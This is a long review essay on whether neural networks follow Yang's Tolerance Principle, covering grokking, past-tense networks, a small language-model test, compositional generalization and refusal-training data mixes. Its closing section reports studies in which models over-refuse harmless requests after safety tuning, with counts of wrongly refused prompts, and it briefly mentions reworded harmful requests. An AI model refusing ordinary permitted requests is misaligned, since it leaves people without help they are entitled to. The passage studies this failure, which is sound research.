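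However, the lack of a rival cannot fully explain why networks and children differ. In Schuler and colleagues' language with six exceptions, "ka" applied to three times as many nouns as any other marker, yet almost all the children did not use it with new nouns. The language had only nine nouns, so the children may have had too few examples for the pattern to stand out.

Training length also differed. Schuler and colleagues' participants heard 72 sentences, while Doshi and colleagues' main network went through its training set 2,000 times and Liu and Lu's networks went through theirs 200,000 times. Under the Tolerance Principle, such repetition should make no difference, but it mattered a great deal for these networks, many of which answered unseen equations correctly only long after they had memorized the training set.

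The test items also differ somewhat. A child who hears "wug" has never met the word, but every number in an unseen equation has appeared in many training equations. The network only has to combine familiar numbers in a new way, as in compositional tasks. It could not add a number outside the table, because it would have no weights for that number.

The size of the training sets doesn't much affect this comparison. If people stop counting after a few hundred items, as Yang suggests, the limit for 6,385 items may never apply to them. But the limit for 300 items is 52 exceptions, or about 17%, which is still half the noise fraction in Doshi and colleagues' main example.

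A more basic problem is that every equation in these training sets appears equally often. As with the infants' equally frequent items, Yang's theory of search time then predicts that a rule is faster than a full list, even at 80% noise (about 3,065 steps against 3,193). The formula derived from that theory predicts a list instead.

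## Networks that learn past tenses and invented grammars

Researchers were training neural networks on real verbs long before anyone studied grokking. *Learning the Past Tense* (David Rumelhart and James McClelland, 1986) described a network that turned English verbs into their past tenses. Irregular verbs are common words and many resemble each other, unlike random wrong answers in an addition table.

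Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to explain why many children say "went" correctly at first, then say "goed", and later return to "went". The usual explanation was that children memorize verbs one by one, then discover a rule and apply it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland argued that a single network could go through the same stages without a separate rule or list of verbs.

### How the network came to overgeneralize

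The network had 460 input units for the sounds of a verb and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense. Each unit stood for a combination of features in three neighboring sounds. Each pair of input and output units had its own weight, and training adjusted the weights when an output unit was wrong. All the verbs therefore shared the same 211,600 weights.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained their network on ten very common verbs, such as "go", "come" and "look", and then added 410 less common ones. They kept another 86 verbs for testing.

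| Stage | Regular verbs | Irregular verbs | Share irregular | Yang's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 passes | 2 | 8 | 80% | 4 |
| Next 190 passes | 336 | 84 | 20% | 69 |

During the first ten passes, the network learned regular and irregular verbs about equally well. Once training included the new verbs, it began to favor forms like "gived" and "gaved" for irregular verbs it had already learned. These forms together outscored the correct ones until about the thirtieth pass. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. These results come from a single training run.

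Rumelhart and McClelland illustrated the cause with a much smaller network. Each input was three numbers, and the rule was to copy the first two and swap 7 and 8 in the third position, so 2-5-8 became 2-5-7. The one exception was 1-4-7, which stayed the same. After 20 rounds of training on just these two examples, the network got each output unit right nearly 90% of the time.

They then trained it on all 18 possible inputs, 17 of which followed the rule. After ten rounds, the network applied the rule to the exception too. After 40, it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, and it took several hundred rounds to get everything right almost every time. In each round, 17 examples pushed the shared weights toward swapping and one pushed against it, so the network learned the exception only once it had nearly stopped making errors on the others. By contrast, the arithmetic networks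 that grokked memorized their wrong answers long before they could apply the rule.

The larger network doesn't fit the Tolerance Principle. Its 420 verbs included 84 exceptions to -ed, more than the limit of 69, yet the network applied -ed even to verbs it had previously learned as irregular. However, it applied the rule less reliably than an English speaker does. Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), noted that it left "hug" and "smoke" unchanged and produced forms such as "typeded" and "steppeded".

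### A jump from 20% to 80% regular verbs

Pinker and Prince's main objection to the network as a model of children was about the ratio of regular to irregular verbs in its training set. Regular verbs went from 20% to 80% of the set in one step, and the network began to overgeneralize at exactly that point. They argued that the opposite change in the training data could just as easily have made the network overgeneralize first and become accurate later.

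Rumelhart and McClelland had acknowledged that their training exaggerated the change. They reasoned that children first learn the most common verbs, many of which are irregular, and that their vocabulary then grows rapidly. Pinker and Prince checked this against the speech of three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, using samples of 713 utterances from each of five stages of development. About half of each child's verbs were regular at every stage, and this share did not rise before the first errors. Sarah began to overgeneralize two stages later than the other two, although she knew a similar number of verbs.

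Plurals are further evidence against the explanation. Only four of the 25 most common English nouns for countable objects are irregular, so children never go through a stage when most of the nouns they know are irregular. Yet Adam said "feet" nine times, starting at two years and four months, before he first said "foots" at three years and nine months.

Small samples of speech probably miss many rare verbs, which are mostly regular, so the true share of regular verbs may have been above 50%. But this bias could hardly hide an increase from 20% to 80%.

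These counts are also a problem for Yang. If half of a child's verbs are irregular, the exceptions to -ed exceed his limit once the child knows eight verbs, but these children knew many more and were already overgeneralizing -ed. Yang could reply that Pinker and Prince counted verbs in any tense, not just those the child had heard in the past tense.

In *Overregularization in language acquisition*, Gary Marcus and colleagues (1992) found no relationship between children's errors and the number or proportion of regular verbs in parents' speech, children's speech or children's vocabularies. Children did make fewer errors on irregular forms that their parents used often. The errors first appeared when children stopped saying things like "Yesterday I walk" and began to mark the past tense of regular verbs reliably. Because recordings of speech are incomplete, the study could have missed a modest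 effect of the ratio.

Pinker and Prince suggested that young children might not yet have recognized "went" as the past tense of "go", and so would have no pairs of forms to learn a rule from. They also suggested that a separate rule-learning mechanism might start working once enough verbs follow a pattern. That idea resembles Yang's, but they did not propose a numerical threshold.

### A critical mass of verbs

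Plunkett and Marchman, in *From rote learning to system building* (1993), avoided the sudden jump by expanding the vocabulary gradually. Jackson, Constandse and Cottrell (1996) report in *Selective attention in the acquisition of the past tense* that the network first learned 20 verbs perfectly. As the vocabulary grew, the network overgeneralized -ed to some irregular verbs but not to others, and it eventually got 97–98% of the regular verbs right.

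The network began to treat old and new verbs differently only after its vocabulary passed a certain size, called a critical mass. Adding a few verbs at a time could therefore produce a relatively sudden change in behavior. The critical mass is a result of the simulation, whereas Yang's limit comes from a formula, and another network might have a different critical mass.

Marcus objected in *The acquisition of the English past tense in children* (1995) that Plunkett and Marchman's network overgeneralized only after an abrupt change in its training, whereas children need no such change. The network also overgeneralized more with verbs that stay the same in the past tense, such as "hit", than with verbs that change their vowel, such as "sing". Children do the opposite, as did Rumelhart and McClelland's older network.

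Jackson and colleagues made all 500 verbs in their vocabulary available from the start. At each step, the best version of their network sampled eight verbs and trained only on the one with the largest error. All five networks trained this way overgeneralized during training, but they had mastered every verb after 125,000 weight updates. Networks that trained on the same vocabulary without this selection got only 85% of the regular verbs right after the same number of updates.

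The networks' own errors, not the researchers, changed the ratio in this experiment. As the networks learned the regular pattern, they selected fewer regular verbs for training, and in one run they never selected some regular verbs. The share of exceptions in a vocabulary can therefore differ from the share in the examples that change the weights.

Of the 500 verbs in the vocabulary, 410 (82%) were regular, but the irregular verbs came up more often, so regular verbs made up only about 41% of tokens. The trained networks still added a suffix to about 90% of new verbs that did not resemble any irregular group, though they also altered the stem in some of these. They extended the pattern that covered most verb types but only a minority of tokens. The 90 irregular verbs slightly exceeded Yang's limit of 80.

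Plunkett's *Connectionists Approaches to Language Processing and Acquisition* (1991) describes earlier simulations that changed the cues but not the ratio. He first assigned invented verbs to regular and irregular classes at random. In a second set, the classes had the same sizes and frequencies, but the verbs in some irregular classes shared sounds, as "sing" and "ring" do. The networks performed better overall with these cues, although they still overgeneralized. Exceptions that shared a cue were therefore easier for the networks to accommodate than the same number of scattered exceptions.

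Five years later, Plunkett (1996), in *Development in a Connectionist Framework*, conceded that the 1986 network had "fundamental design problems". He still defended its central lesson that different behavior with regular and irregular verbs does not prove there are two separate mechanisms.

The debate was also about whether children learn the rule suddenly or gradually. In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002), McClelland and Patterson argued that the evidence favored networks, which predict gradual learning, over a separate rule system, which predicts sudden learning. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) wrote that it was "not clear who 'won' the debate".

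### Recurrent networks and German plurals

In 2018, Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell revived the debate with a recurrent network, which processes a word one sound or letter at a time. It learned the English past tense much more accurately than the early networks had, but later researchers found that the past tenses it produced for invented words often differed from the ones people produced.

Belth and colleagues compared this network with their own program, which uses the Tolerance Principle to determine which rules to adopt. On English past tenses, the program was more accurate at every vocabulary size they tested, from 100 to 1,000 verbs. On German plurals, it was more accurate with up to 240 nouns, but the difference was not significant beyond that. Before the program adopted a rule for English past tenses, it memorized every verb in its training set. When it began to apply -ed, it overgeneralized,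 and its accuracy on the irregular verbs dropped.

German is a useful test because no plural ending covers a majority of nouns. Kate McCurdy and colleagues gave 24 invented nouns to German speakers and to the recurrent network, which had trained on about 8,700 nouns. They found no correlation between the speakers' and the network's preferences for any ending. Belth and colleagues' program trained on only 400 nouns, and its preferences correlated significantly with people's for every ending except -e.

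But that result came from a version of the test in which the program was not given the nouns' gender. The German speakers had seen each noun with the neuter article "das". When the program also treated the nouns as neuter, its correlation with the speakers' answers was negative for two of the five endings. Belth and colleagues point out that the speakers may have ignored the article and relied on the nouns' sounds, and the comparison favors the Tolerance Principle only if they did.

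### A direct test on a small language model

A program that uses the Tolerance Principle cannot show whether a network would follow the principle on its own. Adam Friedman, Stevan Harnad and Rushen Shi (2026) tested whether networks do in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*. They modeled the first of their two experiments on the infant experiments on word order, which Shi had run.

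Friedman and colleagues used BabyBERTa, a small transformer that other researchers had designed to learn from about as much language as a young child hears. It trains by predicting hidden words in a sentence. They trained many copies from scratch, each on its own set of invented sentences.

Every sentence consisted of three made-up words followed by the same words in a different order. In rule-consistent sentences, the first two words switched places (ABC-BAC), and in exceptions the last two did (ABC-ACB). The researchers varied the number of sentences, the share of exceptions, and whether the model went through the sentences four or ten times.

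They then tested each model on 1,000 pairs of sentences made from words it had never seen. One sentence in each pair followed the rule, and the other had the order ABC-CAB, which never occurred in training. A model answered correctly if it assigned a higher probability to the sentence that followed the rule, so guessing would score 50%.

The second experiment used a simpler rule. The models trained on strings of 16 binary digits. Most strings began with 1, and the exceptions began with 0. The other 15 digits were random. In the test, the two strings in each pair differed only in the first digit. Friedman and colleagues averaged the scores of three models for each condition, whereas each result in the first experiment came from a single model.

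### Repetition and the amount of training

The models needed far more examples than infants do, even when the examples included no exceptions. Infants in Shi and Emond's study heard 16 sentences four times each, or 64 presentations in all.

| Task, without exceptions | Distinct examples | Passes | Total presentations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | No learning |
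| Word order | 4,000 | 4 | 16,000 | No learning |
| Word order | 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | Some learning |
| Word order | 4,000 | 10 | 40,000 | Substantial learning |
| Word order | 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 | About the same |
| First digit | 400 | 4 | 1,600 | Better than guessing |
| First digit | 200 | 10 | 2,000 | Better than guessing |

Repetition made a large difference, contrary to the Tolerance Principle. Training on 4,000 sentences ten times worked about as well as training on 10,000 sentences four times, although the second set had two and a half times as many types. Friedman and colleagues note that the number of types could still play some role.

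The total number of presentations is enough to explain the word-order results in the table. The models trained on 16 examples at a time, so 16,000 presentations were only 1,000 training steps, and the models that failed may have stopped training too early. The experiment therefore does not establish a minimum number of distinct sentences. It is also hard to compare with the arithmetic experiments, where networks often trained on the same examples thousands of times.

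### No jump at the predicted limit

The Tolerance Principle allows 482 exceptions in 4,000 sentences (12%) and 1,085 in 10,000 (11%). The models often scored well with more exceptions than these limits, and their accuracy declined gradually as the share of exceptions rose.

Friedman and colleagues also checked whether accuracy dropped at the limit. For a given number of sentences and passes, they fitted one straight line to the scores below the limit and another to the scores above it, then tested for a significant gap between the two lines. They did this for six sets of results from each experiment and found no significant drop. The test could have missed a small drop, particularly in the first experiment, which had only one model per condition. But the principle predicts a fall from full learning to guessing, and a drop that large would be difficult to miss.

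The first experiment tested the rule against an order that the models had never seen, not against the order in the exceptions, so the high scores don't show that the models preferred the rule to the exceptions. For example, a model trained on 60% ABC-BAC and 40% ABC-ACB might learn only that both orders occur. It would still prefer ABC-BAC to the unseen ABC-CAB and could score 100%.

The decline in accuracy is also ambiguous. The untrained order, ABC-CAB, ends with the same word as the exceptions, ABC-ACB. More exceptions might therefore make the untrained order less surprising, even if the rule had not weakened.

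Shi and Emond's test of infants had the same form, but its exceptions kept their original order, so no second reordering competed with the rule. In the language-model experiment, every exception followed the same alternative order. The models could not predict a sentence's order from its words, so they could not learn when to apply each order.

In the second experiment, the models had to choose between the rule and the exception, which avoids the problem with the comparison. Accuracy again fell gradually, with no significant drop at the limit. This result is better evidence against the Tolerance Principle as a description of these models.

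However, the score records only which string a model gives the higher probability, not how much higher. Suppose 150 of 500 training strings (30%) begin with 0, well over the limit of 80 exceptions. A model that learned only the proportions would give 1 a probability of 70% at the start of every string and score 100%. A model that gave 1 a probability of 99% would also score 100%. Adults in Schuler and colleagues' experiment matched proportions like the first model, and the score cannot distinguish that behavior from a productive rule.

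A model that matched the proportions perfectly would keep scoring 100% until half the strings were exceptions, so proportion matching does not explain the gradual decline. The decline more likely occurred because the models had trained only briefly, and the random digits in a string still influenced their predictions for the first digit.

### What a stronger test would need

A better version of the word-order experiment would let models identify the exceptions. For example, each sentence could begin with an invented verb, and each verb would always take the same word order. Most verbs would follow the rule, and the model would have to memorize each of the others. After training, researchers could check whether the model had learned the exceptional verbs, then test it on new ones. Friedman and colleagues tested only new items, so their results do not show whether the models had memorized any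 exceptions.

The test should use new verbs and compare the probability of the rule's order with that of each exceptional order. Scattered exceptions would require several different orders, since a single alternative order forms a competing pattern. Both scattered exceptions and a single alternative order would be worth testing, because random errors and consistent false rules had very different effects in Krestnikov's experiments.

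The models should also train until their performance stops improving, and the total number of training steps should stay the same when the number of verbs changes, so that a larger vocabulary doesn't also mean more training. Common verbs should appear more often than rare ones, as Yang's derivation assumes, and each condition needs many models, with results reported separately for each. Repeating the experiment with different strengths of weight decay would show whether any threshold depends on the training method, as it did in the arithmetic networks.

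As with children, the most informative test would keep the share of exceptions constant and change only the number of items. With 15% exceptions, a rule over 500 verbs would have 75 exceptions, under the limit of 80, while a rule over 1,000 verbs would have 150, over the limit of 144. If the Tolerance Principle applied to language models, they would extend the rule to new verbs after training on the 500 verbs but not after training on the 1,000, even though the larger set has twice as many verbs that follow the rule.

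## Compositional tasks and the variety of examples

A training set with more verbs is also more varied, and variety might help a model learn a rule regardless of the share of exceptions. Researchers can study variety on its own in tasks without exceptions. Many of these tasks test compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a person who learns the invented verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice".

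### A verb that appears only by itself

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether neural networks could do the same. Their dataset, SCAN, pairs simple English commands with sequences of actions. For instance, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left twice, jump once and take three steps. SCAN's 13 words combine into 20,910 commands.

Recurrent networks trained on a random 80% of the commands did very well on the rest, and the best one got 99.8% of them right. One network reached about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands.

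The networks failed when the researchers withheld a particular kind of combination from training. In one test, the training set contained all the commands with "walk", "run" and "look", but "jump" only by itself. The best network got 1.2% of the longer commands with "jump" right.

No training example contradicted the rule for "twice". Under Yang's Sufficiency Principle, a learner who has heard three of four verbs follow a rule should extend it to the fourth, since the limit for four verbs is 2.9 unheard ones. The absence of exceptions was not enough to make these networks extend the rule.

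The networks did much better on "turn left", which also appeared only by itself. The best one got 90.3% of the new commands right. Many other commands, such as "walk left", include turning left, so the networks had already produced that action in many combinations.

Lake and Baroni then added a few longer commands with "jump" to the training set.

| Distinct longer commands with "jump" in training | Accuracy on new ones |
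|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% |
| 8 | 38.3% |
| 16 | 77.8% |
| 32 | 88.4% |

In every case, commands with "jump" made up about 10% of the examples the network saw, and the total amount of training stayed the same. The number of types rose while the share of tokens did not, so variety must explain the improvement. This fits Yang's view that types matter more than tokens, but accuracy rose gradually, without the sudden change he predicts.

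A small translation experiment gave a similar result. After training on 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" and its French translation, a network correctly translated only one of eight new sentences with "daxy". Using 100 copies instead made no difference. The network translated all eight sentences correctly when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which it had seen in 80 different constructions.

### More words, more structures or more data

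The failures on SCAN were those of an early generation of networks. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) describes transformers that generalized on SCAN after training with more verbs. Transformers also generalized well from fewer verbs when some verbs appeared in many more combinations than others, as long as the distribution was not too skewed.

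Other researchers have reached nearly perfect scores by adding recombined examples to the training data or by redesigning the network. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), adding examples probably lengthens training, and nobody has shown that the more drastic redesigns work beyond such tests.

A later dataset, COGS, requires networks to translate English sentences into logical formulas. Some of its tests put a familiar word in a new position. For example, "hedgehog" is always the subject of a sentence in training but may be the object in the test. Others put a familiar structure in a new position. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training, and the test includes sentences such as "The pizza in the oven burned." Several studies found that transformers could handle familiar words in new positions but not familiar structures.

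Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) argue in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* that this difference comes from the data. COGS contains many different words but few structures. They measured variety by counting the ways a grammar can build a phrase. "A cat" and "the mice" count as one way, and "a cat on a mat" as another, so replacing "cat" with "dog" adds a new sentence but no variety by this measure.

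Researchers added adjectives, plurals and verb tenses to COGS and generated more than a hundred versions of SCAN. Transformers did better on the test with structures in new positions when the training data contained more ways of building noun phrases. Across the experiments, variety in the training data was as closely related to success with new structures as to success with new words.

Some researchers consider the structural tests unfair. Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training data should show each grammatical function with every kind of phrase it can take. If phrases like "the cake on the plate" are always objects in the training data, the data does not establish that they can be subjects. Moisio and colleagues think this standard is too strict. Even if it is, another possible reason for failure is that the network learned a narrower rule that fits the training data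 equally well.

More data of the same kind has limited benefit. In *-CFQ* (2020), larger training sets kept reducing errors, but compositional generalization remained difficult at every size. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) separately varied the amount of data, the number of concepts and the share of possible combinations in image experiments. Generalization depended on the variety of the data, not just its amount. When training covered more combinations, the networks learned to represent each concept as a separate component that they could add to others. The researchers proved that a network with this structure can generalize perfectly from only a few combinations.

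Large language models have largely overcome the original difficulty. Moisio and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jabbar and colleagues in which pre-trained models easily handled phrases like "the pizza in the oven" as subjects. These models had seen such sentences in their pre-training data, which is larger and more varied than COGS, so their success does not show whether size or variety matters more.

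Training on combined tasks can also help a language model with cases it hasn't practiced. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a model trained this way built search trees and graphs better than the original model on every input distribution tested, although it improved less on graphs with few connections. Researchers still use the older datasets to compare training methods, as in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026).

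### Four pairs of functions with irregular meanings

Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) studied what networks do with exceptions in a compositional task. In *Compositionality decomposed*, they trained networks to edit strings of letters. The function "echo" repeats the last letter and "reverse" reverses the order, so "reverse echo A B C" gives C C B A. The main dataset had about 85,000 training examples, averaging 5.2 functions each.

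The researchers then gave four pairs of functions irregular meanings: "reverse echo", "prepend remove_first", "echo remove_first" and "prepend reverse". For example, "reverse echo A B C" now gave A B C C. Each function kept its usual meaning outside these pairs. The training data never showed the regular meanings of these pairs, so a network that gave the regular answer was overgeneralizing from other examples.

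They set the number of exceptions for each pair at 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1% or 0.5% of the number of times the rarer of its two functions occurred. These percentages are not shares of the whole training set or of the pair's own occurrences, all of which were irregular.

If the rarer function occurs 40,000 times, for example, 0.1% is 40 exceptions. The actual numbers were probably similar, because the ten functions occur about 440,000 times in total in the training set.

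| Setting | Exceptions per pair, if the rarer function occurs 40,000 times | What the transformer did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4 | Kept applying the rule and never learned the exceptions |
| 0.05% | 20 | Overgeneralized during training |
| 0.1% | 40 | Applied the rule to 88% of the exceptions at its peak, then learned them |
| 0.5% | 200 | Hardly overgeneralized |

At 0.1%, the share of exceptions to which the network applied the rule peaked at 79% for a convolutional network, which processes neighboring words together, and 68% for a recurrent network. The recurrent network often stopped applying the rule without learning the exception, giving answers that matched neither. All these figures are averages of three runs. Hupkes and colleagues caution that other training settings could change the results.

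The transformer applied the rule first and learned the exceptions later, the opposite order from the arithmetic networks that grokked. This may be because tens of thousands of varied examples showed each function's regular meaning, while each irregular pair was rare.

The experiment reveals little about how many exceptions a rule can survive, because even at 0.5% there were only about 800 exceptions in all, or 1% of the training set. If every training example counted as an item, the Tolerance Principle would allow about 7,500. The results instead suggest that a network needs a minimum number of exceptions before it learns them, since the transformer applied the rule to everything when there were too few. This is similar to the minimum share of biographies that Gu and colleagues found.

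These exceptions also shared a cue. "Reverse echo" always had the same irregular meaning, so 200 examples of it might have taught the networks a second rule. Hupkes and colleagues say the networks memorized the exceptions, but they measured this on the irregular training examples. Testing the same function pairs on new strings would show whether the networks had memorized the answers or learned a second rule. Exceptions without a shared cue might need more repetition to be learned.

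Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024) report in *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* that researchers have used this test less than others from the same paper. In *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, Duneau (2025) adapted it to models that follow the grammar of a text, some neural networks and others quantum circuits. The neural networks and quantum circuits responded differently to exceptions, and the neural networks were more prone to overfitting across all the tests.

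### Basic facts and the facts that follow from them

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied a different ratio. They trained transformers on basic facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and on facts inferred by combining two of them, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The actual facts were about invented entities. The researchers then tested whether the networks could infer facts that were not in the training set.

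The experiments varied the number of inferred facts for each basic fact. This differs from a ratio of rule-consistent examples to exceptions because neither kind of fact breaks the rule. The inferred facts all follow it, and the basic facts are the material it combines.

At a ratio of 7.2, a transformer learned its training facts in about 14,000 steps, but until then it got at most 9.2% of new inferences right. It approached perfect accuracy on these inferences only after about 50 times as many steps. At a ratio of 18, it got 96.7% of new inferences right before it had finished learning the training facts.

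The researchers also varied the number of entities, and therefore the total amount of data, while keeping the ratio at 9. This made little difference to the delay between learning the training facts and generalizing. They concluded that the distribution of the data matters, not a critical dataset size.

Their explanation is nevertheless similar to Varma and colleagues'. A network that memorizes must store every basic fact and every inferred fact. A network that uses the rule stores the basic facts, plus a second copy of those used as the second step in an inference. With 1,000 basic facts, the comparison is as follows.

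| Inferred facts per basic fact | Facts stored by memorizing | Facts stored with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,500 | At most 1,500 |
| 7.2 | 8,200 | At most 2,000 |
| 18 | 19,000 | At most 2,000 |

Doubling the number of basic facts at the same ratio doubles the amount a model must store whether it memorizes or learns the rule, so the rule's relative advantage stays the same. In modular addition, more data increases only the amount that memorizing must store, so the two findings are compatible.

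The ratio also determined what share of the possible combinations the network saw. Each entity had 20 basic facts, and the researchers set aside 5% of all basic facts for a separate test, so each remaining fact could begin about 19 inferences. A ratio of 7.2 therefore covered about 38% of the possible inferences, and a ratio of 18 covered about 95%. A higher ratio may help partly because it gives wider coverage, as in SCAN.

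The basic facts set aside for the separate test appeared in training, but never as part of an inference, and the transformer could not combine them even after two million training steps. Wang and colleagues found that the network looked up the first fact of an inference in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, which stored only facts that had been the second step of an inference in training. The network had therefore learned a rule that worked for only some facts, although the training data contained no exceptions.

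The transformer did learn to compare facts of this kind, such as two people's ages. It looked up both facts in the same layers, so it did not need a second copy of either. How widely a rule applied therefore depended on the task and the network's design as well as the ratio.

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, tried the method on questions based on Wikipedia. The original data had only about one inferred fact for every two basic facts, and a transformer trained on its comparison questions memorized them but did not later improve on new ones. The researchers used a language model to generate more facts and questions.

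| Task | Ratio before and after | Accuracy on entirely new combinations, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two facts | 0.5 → 8 | 59% → 96% |
| Combining two or more facts in sequence | 0.5 → 6.25 | 3% → 7% |

Abramov and colleagues give 3.6 as an approximate threshold for slow generalization. Both tasks exceeded it, but the network generalized to entirely new combinations only on the comparison task. On combinations closer to the training data, the network got 93% of the sequential questions right, so it had again learned a limited rule.

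The experiment does not isolate the effect of the ratio, which rose 16-fold while the number of comparison questions rose more than 130-fold, from 60 to 8,000. Nearly all the questions in the larger set were artificial, so success on it is limited evidence about ordinary text.

Abramov and colleagues also report that false generated facts could improve reasoning. Such facts can still be consistent with the inference rule. If a training set falsely places the Louvre in Spain, the conclusion that the Louvre is in the same country as the Prado still follows from the rule. A wrong inference from true facts would be an exception.

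### Wavering between two rules

Training examples can also fit two different rules. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) describes small transformers trained to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network could produce this question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front.

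The rules give different answers for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Questions formed from such statements appeared only in the test.

The networks also practiced copying statements. In some statements, a clause such as "who doesn't sing" interrupted the main sentence. In others, any extra clause came at the end. Copying does not show how to form a question, but it affected which rule the networks learned. All 50 networks failed to learn the correct rule when none of the copied statements had an interrupting clause, but networks strongly favored that rule when all the copied statements had one.

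When the training data mixed both kinds of examples, networks trained on the same data could learn different rules. Some consistently used the correct rule and others the simpler one, depending on their random starting points. Many never settled on either, and their accuracy on the test questions rose and fell throughout training. All the networks scored 100% on new questions of the ambiguous kind, so an ordinary test would not have revealed these differences.

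Qin and colleagues then varied the number of sentence structures among the copied statements. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" use different words but have the same structure. Each training set still had 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements, and every statement had an interrupting clause.

| Distinct structures | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable memorization of familiar structures |
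| 5 to 20 | Unstable behavior on the test questions |
| 50 or more | The correct rule, learned reliably |

The networks in the first group applied the correct rule to structures they had seen, but not to new ones. They had plenty of examples, with 50,000 statements, but the examples weren't varied enough.

In another experiment, 99% of the statements had no interrupting clause, and the researchers changed only the variety of structures in the remaining 1%. With few structures, the networks again memorized. With an intermediate number, their behavior was unstable, and with many, they reliably learned the simpler rule. The ratio stayed at 99 to 1, so it cannot explain why some networks formed a general rule and others did not. But the ratio influenced which rule they formed, since the networks learned the correct rule when every statement had an interrupting clause.

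## Refusal training with different mixes of examples

Refusal training gives a language model the same kind of choice that Qin and colleagues gave their networks. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers, which makes those replies more probable. The model can fit these examples with a rule about harm or a rule about alarming words.

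Researchers need two measures to tell these rules apart. The first is how often the model refuses harmful requests that weren't in its training data. The second is over-refusal, preferably measured on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Neither means much alone, since a model can score perfectly on the first by refusing everything and on the second by answering everything.

A model can learn to prefer refusals in its training examples and still not refuse new harmful requests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes several attempts to teach refusal to a small Brazilian Portuguese model. One attempt trained the model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. The model came to rank the refusal higher in nearly every training pair, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. Training the model to reproduce written refusals worked much better, and the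 other studies described here mostly use that method.

### A few hundred refusals

In an early experiment, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three open models on mixes of 20,000 ordinary instructions and between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals of harmful requests. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the total, made the models substantially safer and hardly affected their abilities. With many more, the models began to refuse harmless requests such as "How can I kill weeds?"

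Safety examples never exceeded 9% of these training sets, so a model can over-refuse even when refusals are a small minority of its examples. Each added safety example increased both the number and the share of refusals, so the experiment cannot show which of the two caused the over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues also did not add harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, so the training data did little to favor a rule about harm over a rule about alarming words.

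### Adding ordinary examples

Menezes and colleagues had the same problem three years later. They expanded their set of harmful requests from 50 to 465 and generated 1,539 refusal examples from it, but kept only 200 general examples, such as ordinary questions and tasks. Over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%.

To find a better mix, they trained six versions of the model on the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to harmless requests. They varied only the amount of general data, from 10% to 60% of the mix. They tested each version on 16 harmful and 34 harmless requests.

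| General data | General examples (approximate) | Refusals as a share of the mix | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 76% | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 |
| 30% | 780 | 59% | 16 of 16 | 5 of 34 |
| 40% | 1,210 | 51% | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 |
| 50% | 1,820 | 42% | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 |
| 60% | 2,730 | 34% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

The version with 20% general data also refused all 16 harmful requests. The drop from 11 wrongly refused requests to two is probably real, but the rise to four at 60% could easily be due to chance, as could the small differences in safety. Menezes and colleagues trained only one model per mix and call the result exploratory.

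Most of these general examples, like the ordinary instructions in Kim and Kim's training set, are not exceptions to a rule about refusing. The Tolerance Principle therefore gives no reason to expect that adding them would change whether that rule is productive. Adding them still reduced over-refusal, perhaps because they kept training the model to answer. The larger mixes also involved more training overall, which could have contributed.

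The best share of refusals in this experiment would be a poor guide for other models. The mix that produced the least over-refusal was 42% refusals, yet Kim and Kim's model refused a question about balloons after training on a mix with only 20%. One likely reason is that Kim and Kim started from models that had only been pre-trained, while the Brazilian model had already been fine-tuned on 291,223 general examples, so refusals made up only about 0.5% of all its fine-tuning examples.

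On larger tests, the final version, with 48% general data, refused 97% of 218 new harmful requests, compared with at most 3% before refusal training, and wrongly refused 9% of 184 harmless ones. The model had clearly learned more than a list of requests to refuse. A few specific examples may also have mattered. An earlier version with almost the same share of general data had refused some requests for advice on helping a friend in crisis. Menezes and colleagues then increased the helpful examples from 145 to 280, partly by repeating examples about crises, and the number of wrong refusals on the small test fell from eight to four.

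### Adding harmless requests that look harmful

Models that refuse a plainly worded harmful request sometimes answer it when someone rewords it. Developers can train models to refuse the reworded requests too, but Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) found in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* that this can make a model treat the style itself as a reason to refuse.

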